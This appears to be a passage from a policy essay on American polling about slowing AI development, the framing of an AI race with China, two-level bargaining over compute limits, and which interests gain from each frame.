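More recent evidence comes largely from polls that vary their questions. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about AI development before and after raising the possibility of China leading. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points but reached only 33 percent, while 50 percent still wanted limits. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed the purpose of the questions.

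In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The proposals differed as well as the wording, so the range does not measure the effect of a frame. The institute wants stronger oversight and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels.

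When the survey offered a choice between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. Only 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for the ban therefore depended heavily on the alternative. A politician who offers standards could draw away most of the voters who would otherwise accept a ban.

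### Polls on slowing down

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI both with and without mentioning China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked about pace without mentioning China. The Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) apparently did not mention it either. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. A Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and a poll in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* included rivalry with China in the choices they offered.

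| Poll | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **China not mentioned** | | |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| **China mentioned** | | |
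| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if America could lose its lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| **International coordination** | | |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Coordinate with allies on standards | 55% support, 26% oppose |

Mentioning China does not reverse the result. In the Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans agreed that countries are competing for the most advanced AI, but most people still wanted to keep the rules. They seem to accept that there is a race without accepting the policy that usually comes with that idea. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with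 China. TIME reported similar scepticism about racing China in 2024, so this is not just a reaction to the accidents of 2026.

But the polls overstate support for restraint in some ways. "Careful" sounds better than "rapid," and the possible loss of the lead is abstract to respondents because opponents of restraint have not yet run advertisements about it. People who say AI is moving "too fast" are complaining about jobs and electricity bills as much as about loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

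The polls are least informative about a mutual slowdown. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordination with allies rather than a deal with China, and even that was less popular than most of the domestic measures it tested. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 percent to 61) and less likely to support coordination with allies (49 percent to 55). A package that paired the two might attract both parties, but the export controls would make it harder for China to accept.

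### Why popular restraint may not become policy

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but few think either party would do it better. Politicians have little reason to act on disapproval that does not move votes between parties.

Opponents of regulation are organised. A company that expects a rule to cost it billions will fight it much harder than a voter who merely likes the rule will defend it. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million for candidates who support its pro-AI agenda. Meta set up two funds of its own.

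Public opinion and official policy on state AI laws can differ widely. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The Trump administration had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

An international agreement also needs domestic support in each country. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a leader as playing at two tables at once, one with the foreign government and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose consent the leader needs at home. Putnam called the deals that a country's domestic audience would accept its "win-set." Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

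Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating a limit on computing power and mainly disagree about how much China may have. The Senate would accept any deal that holds China to 40 percent of the American level or less, and Beijing's leaders would accept 30 percent or more, so a deal between 30 and 40 percent could succeed. If a campaign about losing the race persuades senators to refuse anything above 20 percent, no deal is possible, even if the two presidents trust each other completely. If senators instead come to see China's fear as a danger to the United States, they might accept 50 percent, which would give the negotiators more room.

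A small win-set can also be an advantage. An American negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate will accept no more than 32 percent may get 32 instead of 38. A president might therefore tolerate some arms-race talk at home because it strengthens his bargaining position abroad. But he then risks being unable to win approval for the deal he wanted. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and SALT II came close to it. A rival may find it hard to tell whether a government was unable to keep its word or never intended to.

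Leaders also need informal approval. Trump can make an arrangement with Xi without asking the Senate, as he did for the incident channel, but he still needs agencies to carry it out and a successor to keep it. Xi faces no hostile legislature, but he depends on ministries, the armed forces and companies to comply.

Messages meant for a domestic audience also reach foreign ones. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant pointed out that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The line was probably written to please Americans, but it also reduced the range of deals that Chinese advocates of restraint could defend.

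### Who gains from the race story

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors published a study of technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race." The Transformer article draws on it to trace how companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI plan, including to support looser copyright rules for training data.

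Companies that sell to the armed forces had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies may still have been sincere, since people who believe that China is a threat may well start companies to counter it and then profit when the government agrees.

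Advocates of restraint also have funders. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded research centres and fellowships that the article links to Biden's policy of denying China advanced chips.

Different groups win and lose under each frame. Most entries here are inferences from what each group sells or wants, and the Chinese column is the more speculative one.

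| Frame | Likely to gain in the United States | Likely to lose in the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Defence contractors and companies that want fewer rules | State regulators and safety advocates | Subsidised chipmakers gain, safety advocates lose |
| Managed strategic competition | Diplomats, and officers who handle crises | Officials who oppose dealing with Beijing | Diplomats gain a channel, which leaders can still close |
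| Race to the top | Companies with good safeguards, and outside evaluators | Companies with weak safeguards | Developers with few published safeguards lose |
| Slowing down while ahead | Leading laboratories, if rules protect their position | Chip exporters, and investors counting on rapid growth | Developers lose access to chips, domestic chipmakers gain customers |
| Common security | Safety researchers | Companies with the most computing power, if ceilings are equal | Safety researchers gain, and so do laboratories that are behind |
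| Long economic contest | Chip exporters and businesses that adopt AI | Laboratories that raise money on the promise of superintelligence | Manufacturers and open-weight developers gain |

A company can have interests on both sides. Anthropic would gain from a frame that rewards safety but would lose some revenue if it had to slow down, which is one reason people disagree so much about its motives.

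The arms-race frame can help companies in China in a similar way. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing's lenient approach may give Chinese AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. This gives Chinese companies a reason to talk about foreign competition when regulators draft rules. But they cannot fund election campaigns or buy advertisements against a national policy, so they have to make their case through internal channels, where outsiders see little of it.

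The Chinese public does not appear to be demanding an AI race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. But it is easy to agree that AI "requires regulation" in a country whose government already regulates it, and some people may hesitate to tell a pollster anything else. The answer also does not show whether Chinese respondents would accept a deal that kept China behind America.

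### Whether frames follow interests

A sceptic would say that companies and officials decide what they want and then choose the frame that justifies it, so changing the frame would not change their decisions.

Chip policy gives some support to sceptics who doubt that frames determine policy, because US officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the same goal of beating China. Biden's officials restricted chip exports, while many of Trump's think the world should run on American technology, including chips sold to China. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei calls such sales "mortgaging our future as a country." At the same event, Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology. Both wanted America to win, but their commercial interests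 differ, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese models and Su's sells chips.

Companies also change their arguments when their costs change. The leading laboratories had said that conflicting state laws would slow them in the race against China. State safety laws then grew more alike, which made them easier to comply with. In May 2026, although competition from China had not eased, both OpenAI and Anthropic backed a safety bill in Illinois, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

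Yet interests do not explain everything. The 2022 chip controls hurt Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and Biden's officials imposed them partly because they believed that whoever reached AGI first might dominate permanently. Although other companies and foundations favoured the controls, it is hard to see why the government would have overridden Nvidia if nobody had believed this.

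The reaction to the September 2026 call for a slowdown is a better test of whether officials invoked China only to help the leading laboratories. If so, they should have dropped the argument when the heads of those laboratories asked to slow down. Trump refused and cited America's lead over China as a reason, even though the frame no longer served the interests of some of the people who had promoted it. A sceptic can reply that chipmakers, investors and a president who wants a booming stock market still had plenty to gain from speed.

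Both views are probably partly right. Someone with billions at stake will seldom change position because of a metaphor, but many legislators have no fixed view on AI and little time to form one. A description that makes one option look reckless may determine their position. Companies seem to think so, since they spend heavily on promoting the descriptions they prefer.

Internal records could show whether the race frame persuaded officials or justified positions they already held. If an official opposed safety rules in memos before mentioning China, the race was a justification. An official who supported such rules until a briefing on Chinese progress was probably persuaded by the briefing. Researchers could also look for people who act against their own interests, such as a senator who votes for chip controls even though a large chipmaker employs thousands of people in the state.

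An experiment with congressional staff would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about a proposed slowdown, randomly assign each person a description of it as either a concession in a race or protection against a shared danger, and ask what they would advise. To learn whether any effect withstands opposition and lasts, researchers would also have to show some of the staff an opponent's attack on the proposal and ask everyone again a few months later.
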